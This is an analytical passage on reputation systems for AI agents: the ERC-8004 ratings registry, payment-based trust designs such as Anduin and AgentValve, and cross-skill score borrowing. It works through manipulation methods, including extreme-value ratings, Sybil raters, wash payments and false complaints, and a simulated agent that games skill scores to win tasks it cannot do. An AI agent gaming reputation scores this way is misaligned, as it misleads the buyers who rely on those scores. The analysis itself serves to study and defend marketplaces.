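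Each issuer decides how to calculate the score. Hood compares issuers to credit bureaus, which keep their formulas secret, and invites companies such as Experian and Equifax to take part. The draft recommends that issuers describe their methods publicly, but it also calls the calculation their "intellectual property and competitive differentiator", which makes independent checking harder. Credit bureaus also have an easier task in some ways. Loan repayments and defaults are usually on record, while an AI agent's poor work is harder to prove. An agent's owner can also register another agent, whereas a person can't easily get a new national identity number.

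The draft acknowledges that it can't stop a compromised issuer from giving any agent any score. It suggests using several independent issuers and publishing the scores in a log. A log could expose an issuer that gave different buyers different scores for the same agent, but it would be less useful than Certificate Transparency. Google knows which certificates it requested and can therefore recognise a false one, but nobody has a similar record of what an agent's score should be.

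Commercial pressure could make scores less reliable. Websites pay the authorities that certify them, and browsers treat all accepted authorities alike, so a site has little reason to pay extra for stricter checks. If agents' owners paid for scores in the same way, issuers would have a reason to be generous. Buyers could stop accepting a careless issuer's scores, but if it had scored a third of the agents in the market, they would have to turn away its honest customers too. Browser makers had the same problem with Symantec.

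## ERC-8004, a public ratings registry for AI agents

Hood's draft leaves scoring to companies that may keep their formulas secret. ERC-8004, a standard for AI agents on the Ethereum blockchain, instead makes individual ratings public and lets anyone calculate scores from them.

A blockchain is a public record copied across many computers, so no single operator can alter or delete entries. Ethereum is a blockchain that also runs small programs called smart contracts, whose rules apply to everyone who uses them. People and agents act through wallets, which are addresses controlled by private keys. Creating a wallet is free, so one person can have thousands, but adding a record to the blockchain costs a small fee. BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base run the same kind of programs and charge lower fees.

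*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed a standard for agents from different organisations to find and assess one another. Singh (2026) lists its authors' employers as MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase. The standard went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 and on BSC and Base a few days later.

### Three registries

The identity registry gives each agent a number and a token that represents ownership of the agent and can be sold. The token can point to a registration file that describes the agent and lists its services.

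The reputation registry stores ratings. The validation registry is meant to store verdicts from independent validators, who might rerun a job or verify a mathematical proof that a particular model produced the result. A late-2025 draft on Ethereum's standards site lets the agent choose its own validator, so a buyer would have to know whether that validator is any good.

A proposed extension, ERC-8294, would let a network of validators do the checking. A buyer could specify the number of validators and how many separate operators they must come from (林, 2026, *Pocket Network Foundation 聯手推 ERC-8294，強化以太坊去中心化 AI 代理驗證*). Someone would still have to find out whether the operators were really separate. Browser makers at first failed to discover that WoSign and StartCom were not.

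### What a rating contains

A rating is a number with up to two tags that indicate what it measures, such as "uptime". It can also name the service and link to a file with details, including proof of payment. Raters can revoke their ratings, but the originals stay visible, and anyone can post a reply.

An agent's owner and authorised operators can't rate it. Everyone else can, whether or not they have ever hired it.

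Earlier drafts were stricter. The late-2025 draft required scores to be between 0 and 100, and a customer needed signed permission from the agent to rate it. In the discussion thread *ERC-8004*, some developers argued for dropping the permission rule because it discouraged feedback without stopping Sybil identities. They were right that a cheat could give its own fake identities permission, but the rule would have made it harder for strangers to attack an honest agent with bad ratings. The deployed version has neither the permission rule nor the 0–100 limit.

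The registry doesn't calculate a transitive trust score. A buyer can give the contract a list of raters and get back the plain average of their ratings for an agent, but the contract doesn't check whether anyone trusts those raters. SATI's *Agent Reputation Guide* explains that each marketplace or other project is supposed to build its own way to filter and weight ratings. In principle, someone could run EigenTrust or MeritRank on the data.

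### Registered agents and ratings

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws on every registration and rating on the three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. It covers only identity and reputation because the validation registry had not launched on any of them.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
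| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Wallets that gave ratings | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings with no evidence of an interaction | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of moving a score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Raters flagged as Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Xiong and colleagues describe the agents in the second row as having a "live" service, but they checked only whether the registration file listed a service, not whether the service responded, so the true share of working agents could be lower. On Ethereum, 53% of agents had no link to a registration file. On BSC, most agents had a valid file, but many files were copies. More than 49,000 agents, nearly all on BSC, used the same description: "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation".

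Registrations have continued to grow. In October 2026, ASPERN, a site that tracks money managed by AI agents, listed 941,317 registrations, 22% of which had a readable file. ASPERN may cover more blockchains than the study did, so the two totals aren't directly comparable.

### Four conditions for a usable score

Xiong and colleagues set four conditions that an average of these ratings must meet before anyone can rely on it:

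1. The ratings measure the same thing on the same scale.
2. A few dishonest raters can't move the average as far as they like.
3. Each rating reflects a real interaction that others can verify.
4. Manipulating the average costs more than the manipulation can earn.

They conclude that the registry meets none of them.

The guide's own examples show the problem with scales. An agent might have a quality rating of 87, a 1 to show that its service is reachable, and a 560 for its revenue in dollars. The average of these is 216, which means nothing. Buyers can average only ratings with the same tag, but people use the same tag differently. On Ethereum, half the ratings tagged "review" were 4 or lower while others went up to 100, probably because some raters gave stars out of five and others gave marks out of 100.

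Because the deployed contract accepts almost any number, a single rating can also move an average anywhere. If an agent has *n* ratings with a mean of *m*, an attacker can change the mean to a target *t* with one rating of

v = (n + 1)t − nm.

The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings and a mean of 99.9. To bring its mean down to zero, an attacker needs a rating of

v = 1,553 × 0 − 1,552 × 99.9 ≈ −155,045.

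The contract accepts numbers as low as −10³⁸, so no agent will ever have enough honest ratings to be safe from this.

Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would stop that attack, but an attacker could still send several ratings. The number of perfect ratings needed to raise the mean to *t* is

k = n(t − m) / (100 − t),

rounded up. For an agent with ten ratings and a mean of 80, getting to 90 takes 10 × 10 / 10 = 10 perfect ratings. Most agents have fewer ratings than that. Among ratings that seemed to use a 0–100 scale, the median agent on each blockchain needed only one perfect rating to reach 90, which is why the attack costs in the table are just the fee for one rating. On Base the fee is about a hundredth of the 29 cents that eBay's penny sellers lost on each sale.

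A long record gives an agent little protection when ratings cost so little. At Base's median fee, an attacker could pull the most-rated agent's mean below 90 with 171 ratings of zero for about 46 cents. Xiong and colleagues recommend replacing the mean with the median or with an average that leaves out extreme ratings. The median is much harder to move because an attacker needs to outnumber the honest raters, but even 1,553 zeros would cost only about $4 in rating fees.

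To estimate what an attacker might gain, the researchers added up the x402 payments that agents on Base had received. Among agents to which they could trace payments, the median total was $0.70, or 259 times the cost of an attack. This shows manipulation is cheap, but an agent's past income isn't the same as what a thief could take from its next customer. The researchers did not look for financial losses caused by false ratings.

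### Ratings without evidence

Almost no ratings came with evidence that the rater had dealt with the agent, such as a payment record or a task number. This evidence is optional, so its absence doesn't prove that the ratings are false. Xiong and colleagues therefore checked whether raters on Base had ever sent the type of digital-dollar payment that x402 uses. Only 6.2% had, and they wrote 5.1% of the ratings. Some of the others may have paid in another way or used a free service.

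Many ratings were probably not based on any work the agents had done. Of the 28,592 rated agents on Base, 11,800 had no link to a registration file, so a customer would have had trouble finding out from the registry what those agents did or how to reach them.

RNWY (2026), a company that scores agents, found in February that one popular agent on Base had 1,511 ratings with an average of 100, all from wallets with no earlier transactions.

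### The shared-funder test

A new wallet is empty, and its owner normally needs some of the blockchain's own currency to pay fees. Xiong and colleagues looked up which wallet had first sent money to each rater. They flagged two raters as Sybil identities if their money came from the same wallet, directly or through other raters. Suppose Mallory's main wallet funds a second wallet, which funds a third, and both new wallets rate Mallory's agent. The test traces both to the main wallet. It also works across blockchains, so Mallory can't avoid it by funding one rater on Base and another on BSC.

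But honest raters can share a funder too. Alice and Ben might buy their first currency from the same exchange, which pays all its customers from one wallet. Or they might join a platform that gives new users enough money for their first few fees. The researchers excluded funders that were smart contracts, which probably removed some of these cases, but they don't mention excluding the ordinary wallets of exchanges or platforms.

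Platforms act for many users of this registry. An account linked to one platform, Nookplot, received 6,975 agent identities on Base and passed 6,909 of them to separate addresses. If such a platform also funded its users' wallets, the test could mistake thousands of customers for one attacker.

On Base, the test flagged 93% of the few ratings that include proof of payment, the same share as for ratings without evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that proof of payment does not show that a rating is honest, because nobody checks it. But 669 of these 770 ratings cited a payment the researchers could find on the blockchain, and all but one of those payments went through a single platform's escrow account. The raters may have been paying their own agents or citing other people's payments, or they may have been real customers whose wallets the platform had funded.

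The best evidence of manipulation is the behavior of particular groups of raters. On BSC, one wallet funded 20 raters who gave 21,863 ratings to 312 agents, and 73% of those ratings were exactly 70. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets that each gave ten ratings of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of those wallets never made another transaction. The shared-funder test would have missed this group because the money came through a smart contract, but the researchers separately traced the money to the operator.

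These groups were almost certainly automated. The overall percentages are less certain, because the test flags every rater with a shared funder, regardless of how the rater behaved. Trust Agent, a small vendor, ran its own Sybil filter on 498 ratings from a sample of 150 agents and flagged 8.8%. Xiong and colleagues flagged 41% of ratings on Ethereum and more than 90% on the other two blockchains. The samples differ, but a gap that large suggests the result depends heavily on the method.

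### What is left after removal

When Xiong and colleagues removed the flagged ratings, about 6,000 of the 34,461 rated agents still had at least one rating. Those 6,000 agents are 3.5% of all registered agents.

Some agents had both flagged and unflagged ratings, so the researchers could compare their scores with and without the flagged ones. On Ethereum, the flagged ratings raised the median agent's score by 11 points, as expected if people were promoting their own agents. On BSC they lowered it by 9.1 points, and on Base they made almost no difference. Some of the raters on BSC may have been attacking competitors. Others may have been running an automated testing service that gave most agents a 70, which would make their ratings repetitive but not necessarily dishonest.

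### Should buyers choose their own raters?

The standard's designers never meant anyone to rely on an average of all ratings. The late-2025 draft warned that Sybil identities could inflate such averages, and the deployed contract calculates an average only after the buyer supplies a list of raters. In an *ERC-8004* forum post, one of the designers argued that people would combine many ratings, weighted by each rater's reputation, rather than base trust on a single one. According to RNWY, De Rossi has said the aim is to give everyone the same data.

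Xiong and colleagues answer that the systems for judging raters don't exist yet. They also point out that filtering by tag doesn't fix inconsistent scales, and that services which calculate scores elsewhere still depend on the same unreliable ratings.

The designers are right about the most dramatic attack, since a buyer who averages ratings from only five chosen raters will never see Mallory's rating of −155,045. Choosing raters works well for something like uptime, where a buyer can pick one monitoring company and ignore everyone else. It is harder for translation quality, because the buyer needs raters who have hired that particular translator, and may not know any.

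A transitive score could help the buyer find good raters, but the registry's ratings mostly cover agents' services, not their judgment of other agents. Using them to choose raters would repeat EigenTrust's mistake with the spies. A draft on Ethereum's standards site treats the two separately and would have agents record whether they trust another agent's judgment, but it belongs to a different standard, ERC-8001.

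Some services already filter the ratings, so Xiong and colleagues slightly overstate the gap. Clicks Protocol's *Clicks Attestor Schema V1* (2026) defines a format for ratings, and raters who follow it can apply to join the protocol's trusted list. Relying on this list avoids most fake ratings but makes buyers dependent on whoever maintains it.

QuickNode (2026), which runs a website for browsing the registry, counts only ratings between 0 and 100 with approved tags. QuickNode's *Reputation formula (v1.3)* combines these with other measures:

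score = 0.50 × feedback + 0.15 × validation + 0.20 × Sybil resistance + 0.15 × reliability.

Without a validation registry, the other three weights grow in proportion. An agent with perfect feedback and reliability but zero for Sybil resistance would get 76 out of 100. If all its praise came from fake accounts, a buyer who looked only at the total could easily miss the fraud. Multiplying the feedback score by the Sybil resistance score would avoid this, because fake praise would add nothing to the total.

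### Proposed changes

Xiong and colleagues recommend a fixed scale for each tag, evidence of a real interaction for each rating, and a cost for rating that rises with the rating's influence. In the *ERC-8004* forum thread, builders have similarly proposed that agents put down deposits. Xiong and colleagues also want the standard to limit the combined influence of raters with the same funder, and to stop any rater in an owner's funding group from rating that owner's agent.

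That last change could do a lot of harm if the groups are wrong. An honest seller who bought currency from a popular exchange would be in the same group as many customers, and the registry would reject those customers' ratings. Mallory could evade the rule by buying from several exchanges.

Another proposal, *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, would combine the ratings that an agent now has separately on each blockchain it uses. Among 159 agents with ratings on both BSC and Base, Xiong and colleagues found no correlation between the two scores. They advise against combining ratings until each registry is more secure, because an attacker could buy ratings where they are cheapest. A rating on Base costs about a twentieth as much as one on Ethereum.

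The researchers sent their findings to the Ethereum team, but no revision of the registry had followed by late October 2026. EconoTimes' *Ethereum Repository Adds Two Draft Proposals for AI Agent Standards* (2026) reports two new draft proposals that month, neither of which deals with ratings. One covers group decisions, and the other covers how agents link to their skills, tasks and identities.

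### Do the ratings form a network?

A transitive score needs chains of ratings, in which the agents that give ratings have also received them. In *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, OB-David looked for such chains in Ethereum data up to 9 June 2026. Agents rarely rated each other, and most ratings came from ordinary wallets with no known link to an agent.

Of 34,338 agents, 95% had never received a rating, 1,473 had one rater, and 179 had two or more. Even if every rating were honest, EigenTrust would have very few chains of ratings to follow. MeritRank's penalty for depending on one connection would apply to about nine in ten of the rated agents.

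People who replied to OB-David suggested that agents might be working together and judging one another without recording it on the blockchain. That is plausible, especially because Ethereum's fees discourage small transactions. Some ratings given by agents may also be hard to recognise, because the registry can link a rating to an agent only if the agent uses the wallet named in its own registration. An agent that uses any other wallet looks like a person.

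OB-David thought Base, where ratings are cheaper and more common, might be a better place to look for a network. But Xiong and colleagues flagged 93% of the ratings on Base, so attackers could have made many of the extra connections there.

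## Trust computed from AI agents' payments

Posting a rating in the ERC-8004 registry costs a few cents at most, whether or not the rating is honest. Faking a payment costs more, because the payer loses the money unless it goes to another account with the same owner. Several designs for agent markets therefore calculate trust from who has paid whom.

### Sales as trust edges

The idea comes from research on eBay, where one user had opened 260 accounts, made up praise for them and stolen more than $717,000. In *Bazaar* (2011), Post, Shah and Mislove proposed linking two users after a successful sale. The link represents trust in both directions, and its capacity is the total value of the pair's successful sales. Before a purchase, the marketplace calculates the maximum flow between buyer and seller through these links. If the flow is less than the price, it can block the sale or require escrow.

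Suppose Alice and Ben have traded £15 worth of goods, and Ben and Dev have traded £10 worth. Alice wants to buy an £8 lamp from Dev, whom she doesn't know. The flow through Ben is £10, so the sale goes ahead. Bazaar puts £8 of each link on hold, which leaves £7 and £2. If Alice is happy with the lamp, Bazaar restores both links and adds a new £8 link between her and Dev. If she complains, Bazaar permanently removes the £8 from both links. If she gives a neutral rating or none, Bazaar restores the links and adds nothing.

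The hold prevents a common fraud in which a seller takes money from many buyers before the first one complains. While the lamp is in the post, Dev can sell only £2 more to people who reach him through Ben. Counting the value of sales also makes penny sales nearly useless for building trust. Even if the land seller on eBay had sold all 304 of his one-cent booklets, he would have gained only $3.04 of capacity, but he wanted at least $2,200 for a plot.

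Dishonest users can steal no more than the total value of their successful trades with honest users, however many accounts they run. This limits the damage but doesn't make fraud unprofitable. A seller with a 10% margin who honestly sells £1,000 worth of goods earns £100 and can then steal £1,000.

Post and colleagues tested Bazaar on 8.9 million ratings from 90 days of trading on eBay's British site. Among users with at least five trades, it wrongly flagged between 1.1% and 4.7% of positively rated sales, depending on the type of goods. They also estimated that it would have flagged £164,792 worth of negatively rated sales, about 36% of the total. Newcomers have no links, so Bazaar would flag all their sales unless friends lent them some links or they left a deposit with the marketplace.

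### Payments over x402

Bazaar needs an operator that can see every sale. On a public blockchain, anyone can see every payment. AI agents now make millions of payments there through x402, a protocol that Coinbase introduced in 2025 and named after the web status code 402, "Payment Required".

When an agent requests something, such as a weather forecast, the server replies with a price, and the agent repeats the request with a signed payment attached. Circle, which issues the digital dollar USDC, explains that the server checks the payment before sending the forecast. A company called a facilitator usually checks the payment for the server and submits it to the blockchain. According to Coinbase, sellers can charge a fixed price or bill for actual use up to an agreed maximum, and most payments are in USDC. The blockchain records who paid whom, how much and when, but not whether the forecast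 arrived or was any good.

Most of these payments don't seem to be purchases from independent sellers. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traced 136.7 million x402 payments, worth $44.1 million, made on Base between September 2025 and June 2026. In 21% of them, the payer and payee were the same wallet or belonged to a closed group that never paid anyone outside it. Another 64% stayed within groups of wallets with a common source of funds or similar signs of a link. Only $187,861 demonstrably went from unlinked buyers to services in Coinbase's public catalogue, although independent trade could total as much as $20.3 million.

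In one group, 337 wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single recipient, which returned 98% of the money to the wallets' funder. This cost the group about $6,900. Ling and colleagues don't claim that anyone meant to deceive, since a company might be keeping its internal accounts this way. But a ranking by number of payments would put that recipient near the top.

### Reputation passed from payer to seller

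TraceRank, an early proposal from Shi and Joo's *Sybil-Resistant Service Discovery for Agent Economies* (2025), tries to discount such payments according to who made them. It gives some wallets a starting reputation based on outside evidence, such as trading results. Each service then receives a fraction of the average reputation of its payers, so new wallets with no reputation add nothing to its score, even if there are ten thousand of them. Larger and more recent payments count for more in the average, but the formula uses the logarithm of each payment so that big spenders don't dominate.

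Using an average causes two problems. If a respected wallet is a service's only customer, the service gets the same score whether the wallet paid a cent or $1,000. An attacker can also lower a rival's score by buying from it. If a respected wallet has paid the rival $100, seven $1 payments from new wallets cut the benefit of that payment by more than half. Shi and Joo left tests of the method to future work.

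### Routes through a fellow customer

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) replaces the global score with a personalised one. The system, designed by researchers at Circle, starts from the providers that a buyer already pays, finds their other customers, and then finds which other providers those customers pay. If Alice and Ben both pay a weather service, and Ben also pays a map service, there is a route from Alice to the map service. Each of the three payments on the route limits how much trust it can carry.

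In the paper's example, Alice has paid the weather service $4. Ben has paid $8 to the weather service and $8 to the map service, and Carla has paid $1 to each. Anduin offers three ways to rate the map service for Alice:

- **Flow** is the maximum flow from Alice to the map service. Ben and Carla have to share Alice's $4, so the rating is 4.
- **Summation** lets each fellow customer use Alice's full $4. Ben carries 4 and Carla carries 1, so the rating is 5.
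- **Amplified flow** multiplies Alice's $4 by the number of fellow customers who also pay the map service, which is two, and lets them share the resulting $8 in any proportion. Ben alone can carry all of it, so the rating is 8.

The second and third ratings reward agreement among customers. Under the first, a hundred customers like Ben would still produce a rating of 4.

### Why more fakes don't help

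Suppose Mallory runs a map service with no honest customers, owns none of the providers Alice uses, and creates fake customers to promote the map service to Alice. To count as Alice's fellow customers, the fakes have to pay one of her providers.

Trust can reach Mallory's service only by passing from Alice to one of her providers, then to a fake customer, and then to the service. The fakes can pay the service any amount, because Mallory gets the money back. But the trust that passes from Alice's providers to the fakes is limited to what the fakes have paid those providers, and that money goes to outsiders. If the fakes have paid the providers $50 in total, at most $50 of trust can reach the service, however many fakes there are.

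The same limit applies to the other two ratings. In the summation rating, each fake can contribute at most what it paid Alice's providers, so together they contribute at most $50. Amplified flow enlarges the first step of the route, from Alice to her providers, but leaves the middle step unchanged.

### Accuracy and attack costs

Ramji and colleagues collected 66 million x402 payments from 16 blockchains, made between March and August 2026 and worth $6.1 million. They calculated ratings from the 90 days up to 21 June, then checked which new provider each buyer paid next. Of 136,646 buyers, only 3,656 paid anyone in the following 30 days, and 813 of those tried a new provider that already had at least two customers. For each of these 813 buyers, who form the test group, Anduin ranked an average of 381 candidates.

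The researchers added a fake provider to the data and estimated the least an attacker would have to spend to move it up the rankings. They compared Anduin with three simpler methods. One ranks providers by overall usage, another by the number of fellow customers who pay them, and the third by how much those customers pay.

| Method | Ranked the buyer's actual choice first | Cost of first place with all 813 buyers | Cost of a top-25 place with all 813 |
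|---|---|---|---|
| Overall usage | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Number of fellow customers | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Fellow customers' spending | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Anduin, flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Anduin, summation | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Anduin, amplified flow | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

Amplified flow is about as accurate as counting fellow customers, but an attacker must pay 23 times as much to reach first place. Counting is cheap to attack because a fake agent counts as a fellow customer after making only a tiny payment to one of the buyer's providers. The flow rating is safe but not very useful, since it produced ties for 78% of buyers.

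The high cost of winning the usage ranking comes from 12.8 million transaction fees, assumed to be 1.7 cents each. But based on an estimate by Ling and colleagues, the average fee on Base was about a quarter of a cent, which would lower the cost to about $33,000. If a facilitator covered the fees, the attacker would pay almost nothing.

Attacking Anduin also costs little in absolute terms. The 813 buyers spent $41,331 in the 90 days, so $8,259 is about 18 days of their combined spending. The largest buyer spent $12,612, and an attacker could take first place with that buyer alone for $291, about two days of its spending. If Anduin had counted fellow customers, the attacker could have done it for $1.86. Whether the attack is worth $291 depends on how much the buyer pays before it notices the fraud. Anduin only ranks providers, so it doesn't limit that amount.

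The fakes have to buy real services from honest providers, so the attack costs less than the amounts in the table if the attacker needs those services anyway or can resell them. The same purchases can promote any number of fraudulent providers, since each extra one needs only payments between the attacker's own wallets. If buyers abandon one fraudulent provider, the attacker can put another in first place for little more than the fees, until the original purchases are more than 90 days old.

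### When a known provider is dishonest

The proof assumes that the attacker owns none of the providers a buyer already uses. On x402 anyone can open a service, so Mallory might run a cheap, good news feed. Suppose Alice has paid it $1. Mallory then creates twenty fake customers, and each pays $1 to the news feed and $1 to Mallory's fraudulent map service. All $40 comes back to Mallory, so the attack costs only the transaction fees.

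Under the flow rating, the map service still scores no more than 1 through the news feed, because Alice has spent only $1 there. But the summation rating counts her $1 once for each of the twenty fakes, so the score is 20. Amplified flow multiplies her $1 by twenty and gives the same score. With a hundred fakes, either score would be 100. The two more accurate ratings therefore stop protecting against fake identities once the buyer has one dishonest provider. The flow rating still protects against them, but it ranked the right provider first for fewer than one buyer in twenty.

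The proof also assumes that the fraudulent service has no honest customers. Ramji and colleagues argue that an honest customer's payment would reflect genuine service, but buyers on x402 pay before they receive anything. If Ben pays $5 to a fraudulent map service and gets nothing, Anduin still counts his $5 as a recommendation. In the earlier example, this would raise the service's summation rating for Alice by 4. Ben cannot withdraw the recommendation, because Anduin uses only payments and has no negative ratings. An attacker could pay to rank first for a few buyers, whose own payments would then promote the service to others.

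### Purchases and quality

The accuracy test measures whether Anduin predicts what buyers buy, not whether they were satisfied. If Anduin predicted that buyers would pay a fraudulent service and they did, the test would count that as correct. Repeat business is better evidence of quality, but 51% of the buyer-provider pairs in the data had only one payment.

One variation makes more use of repeat business by counting the days on which a customer paid a provider instead of the amount paid. It raised the accuracy of amplified flow from 22.8% to 25.5%. A fake customer would have to keep paying for weeks to match a loyal one. The researchers didn't estimate the cost of an attack because they had no way to put a price on the waiting. But a patient attacker can run thousands of wallets in parallel, which takes no longer than running one.

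Automated groups of wallets could also have made Anduin look more accurate than it is. If one operator runs a hundred wallets that all pay the same services in the same order, any method based on fellow customers can easily predict the next payment. Ramji and colleagues removed payments from a wallet to itself but don't mention removing linked groups. Their 90-day period falls within the period Ling and colleagues studied on Base, where such groups made most of the payments.

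### A limit on how much buyers can lose

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, October 2026) limits how much a buyer can pay, as Bazaar did, but replaces the marketplace operator with a smart contract. A buyer's software finds one or more paths of trust edges to the seller and submits them along with the payment. The contract checks that the paths have enough free capacity, reserves the amount on every edge, and passes the money to the seller. Anyone can run the path-finding software, and it doesn't need to be trustworthy, because the contract rejects any path that lacks the capacity.

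Ratings have the same effect as in Bazaar, except that edges have a direction. If Alice is happy with Dev's work, her trust in Dev grows by the amount she paid, but Dev's trust in her does not. If she complains, every edge on the path permanently loses the reserved amount. If she says nothing before a deadline, the contract releases the reservation.

Suppose honest agents have two trust edges to Mallory's identities, each with a capacity of $10. Every payment from an honest agent to Mallory has to use one or both of these edges. If Alice pays one of Mallory's identities $15, only $5 of capacity is left for everyone else until she rates the job. Honest agents can therefore have no more than $20 at risk at once, however many identities Mallory creates. Anduin doesn't reserve capacity this way, so a hundred buyers could follow the same recommendation on the same day and all lose money.

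The first edges come from trust roots, which Zhang and colleagues assume are honest. A new provider can buy an edge from a root for a nonrefundable fee equal to the edge's capacity. After paying $10 for an edge, Mallory can steal $10 from the first customers, but that only recovers the fee.

But the limit applies at any one moment, not to total losses over time. Mallory could do $10 of good work, earn a $10 edge from a satisfied customer, and then cheat. Mallory could also sell faulty work that takes a long time to check, such as a security review. If the deadline passes before the buyer finds the fault, the contract releases the capacity and Mallory can use it again. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this allows repeated losses. A later deadline would help, but it would also tie up honest agents' capacity for longer.

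### Using up honest agents' trust

Complaints destroy capacity, so a dishonest buyer can harm honest agents by making false ones. Suppose AgentValve allows paths of up to six edges. Mallory pays Ben, an honest agent, $10 for a real job and gives him a good rating, which creates a $10 edge from Mallory to Ben. Mallory then sends $10 along a path that starts with this edge, passes through Ben and four more honest agents, and ends at another of Mallory's identities. When Mallory complains about the payment, each of the four edges between the honest agents loses $10. Mallory has destroyed $40 of their capacity and got the second $10 back.

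The attack also uses up the edge from Mallory to Ben, so Mallory has to pay an honest agent again before repeating it. Zhang and colleagues prove that if paths can have at most *H* edges, attackers can destroy at most *H* − 1 times what they have paid honest agents. A closer calculation lowers the multiple to *H* − 2 when *H* is at least three, which matches the $40 in the example. The limit is based on gross payments, so an attacker who gets a refund, or wanted the job done anyway, loses less than the amount paid.

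Many of the connections in a trust network can depend on a few edges. In a test network of 1,628 edges built from payments on Ethereum, removing the edge that lay on the most paths disconnected 12% of the pairs of agents that had a path between them. Removing 50 edges chosen this way disconnected about half. An attacker would still need suitable paths through those edges. In a larger artificial network with many alternative paths, removing 5% of the edges disconnected fewer than 2% of pairs.

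New providers are easier to hurt. If an honest newcomer has bought a $10 edge from a trust root, a rival can hire it for $10, receive good work and complain anyway. The newcomer keeps the payment but loses its only edge and has to pay another entry fee. A buyer can also block capacity without complaining by leaving a payment unrated until the deadline and then making another payment.

### Ten thousand fakes and a sparse network

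Zhang and colleagues tested AgentValve with up to 10,000 fake identities. They marked parts of the Ethereum network as belonging to an attacker, attached the fakes to them, and measured how much honest agents could lose. This possible loss stayed the same however many fakes they added. Under two global scores used for comparison, it grew in proportion to the number of fakes, up to 10,000 times the original amount.

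This confirms that the program works as designed, but it gives little evidence of how well attackers would do in a real market. The fakes had trust edges only to the attacker's own identities, and the proof already shows that such edges make no difference. The test didn't let the attacker win new edges from honest agents by doing small jobs. The researchers had also adjusted the global scores so that each fake would add the same amount of possible loss, which explains the factor of 10,000.

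The test of ordinary payments is more informative. The Ethereum network linked 1,055 owners of registered agents who had paid one another between January and August 2026. The test treated every buyer as satisfied, which probably made the network look better than it was. Even so, only 1.8% of possible buyer-seller pairs had any path between them. Of 100 requests between connected pairs, AgentValve approved 41 when paths could have up to six edges and 50 when they could have up to ten. Most of the other requests failed because the network lacked the capacity to carry them.

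Longer paths allow more payments but give attackers more edges to destroy. If paths have at most two edges, an attacker can destroy no more capacity than it has paid for, but AgentValve approved only 13 of the 100 requests under that limit. With longer paths, it approved nearly all requests in the artificial networks, but every agent there had six outgoing edges, and no agent market is known to be that well connected.

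The checks also cost too much for small purchases. Approving a payment between two agents with a direct trust edge costs about $0.04 to $0.21 on Ethereum, while the median x402 payment is one cent. Using a cheaper blockchain or approving many small payments together would help.

### Newcomers and larger purchases

Anduin can't rate anything for a buyer that has never paid anyone, and a new provider has no rating until one of the buyer's fellow customers has tried it. Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers start with a list of approved providers, but those buyers would then have to trust whoever draws up the list. These gaps in ratings could affect most buyers. Ling and colleagues found that 73% of paying wallets on Base were active on only one day, and that the busiest sellers had almost no customers in common. Anduin needs shared customers to connect a buyer to providers it hasn't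 paid before.

Attackers have had little to gain so far, because the $6.1 million in Anduin's data comes to about $39,000 a day across all 16 blockchains. The danger may be greater when an agent with a history of small payments makes a large one. If an agent has spent $50 on data feeds and now wants to hire a programmer for $5,000, Anduin will rank the candidates using only that $50 of payments, and an attacker might reach first place for a few dollars. AgentValve would block the $5,000 payment unless the agent had paths with that much capacity. But the median edge in the Ethereum network could carry only about $12, so AgentValve would also block such payments to nearly all honest programmers.

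## How a good record can cover for bad conduct

A market could score each skill separately, so that an agent couldn't use a record of selling data feeds to win programming work. But an agent that has done 200 jobs may have done only two of the kind Alice needs, and a score based on two jobs is mostly luck. Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, studied filling such gaps with results from related skills. They found that this can let an agent use easy work to earn trust for work it has never done.

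### Borrowing from related skills

The method averages an agent's results across skills, with related skills counting for less:

score = Σ(weight × tasks × average result) / Σ(weight × tasks).

Each sum covers all skills. The skill in question has a weight of 1, related skills have a smaller weight, β, and unrelated skills have a weight of 0. Results range from 0 to 1, and software checks them, so nobody has to trust a rater.

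Suppose β is 0.1. Ben has done four payment tasks with an average result of 0.5, and 40 bill-splitting tasks with an average of 0.9. His score for payments is

(4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 40 × 0.9) / (4 + 0.1 × 40) = 0.7.

Xia and Wang measure success by routing regret, the difference in ability between the best available agent and the one the system picks. In a simulation where each agent had done one task per skill, borrowing cut regret from 0.176 to 0.107. The benefit disappeared once agents had many results in every skill.

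Xia and Wang took their real data from published logs of AppWorld, a test in which agents operate simulated apps. The 14 agents combined several language models from around 2024, such as GPT-4o, with different software for planning and using tools. Each had attempted 168 tasks across seven apps. Different agents were best at phone, payment and music tasks. Picking the best agent for each app gave an average result of 0.784, against 0.743 for always using the best all-round agent. They used the same results to pick the agents and to measure them, so part of that small gain is probably luck. On a harder set of tasks the gain was only 0.01.

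### One easy task is enough

Xia and Wang then added an attacker to the data. It had a perfect record in note-taking, had never attempted a phone task and couldn't do one. Agents that were good at notes also tended to be good at phone tasks (the correlation was 0.86), so borrowing between the two skills looked reasonable. After *B* note-taking tasks, the attacker's score for phone tasks was

(0.1 × *B* × 1) / (0.1 × *B*) = 1.

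*B* cancels out, so one easy success counts as much as 24. The system sent phone tasks to the attacker, and regret on those tasks rose from 0 to 0.94, where 1 is the worst possible.

The attack also distorted a test of whether separate skill scores were worth having. For this pair of skills, separate scores improved the average result by 0.19, but with the attacker's record included, they appeared to lower it by 0.06. An operator could have concluded that a single global score was better.

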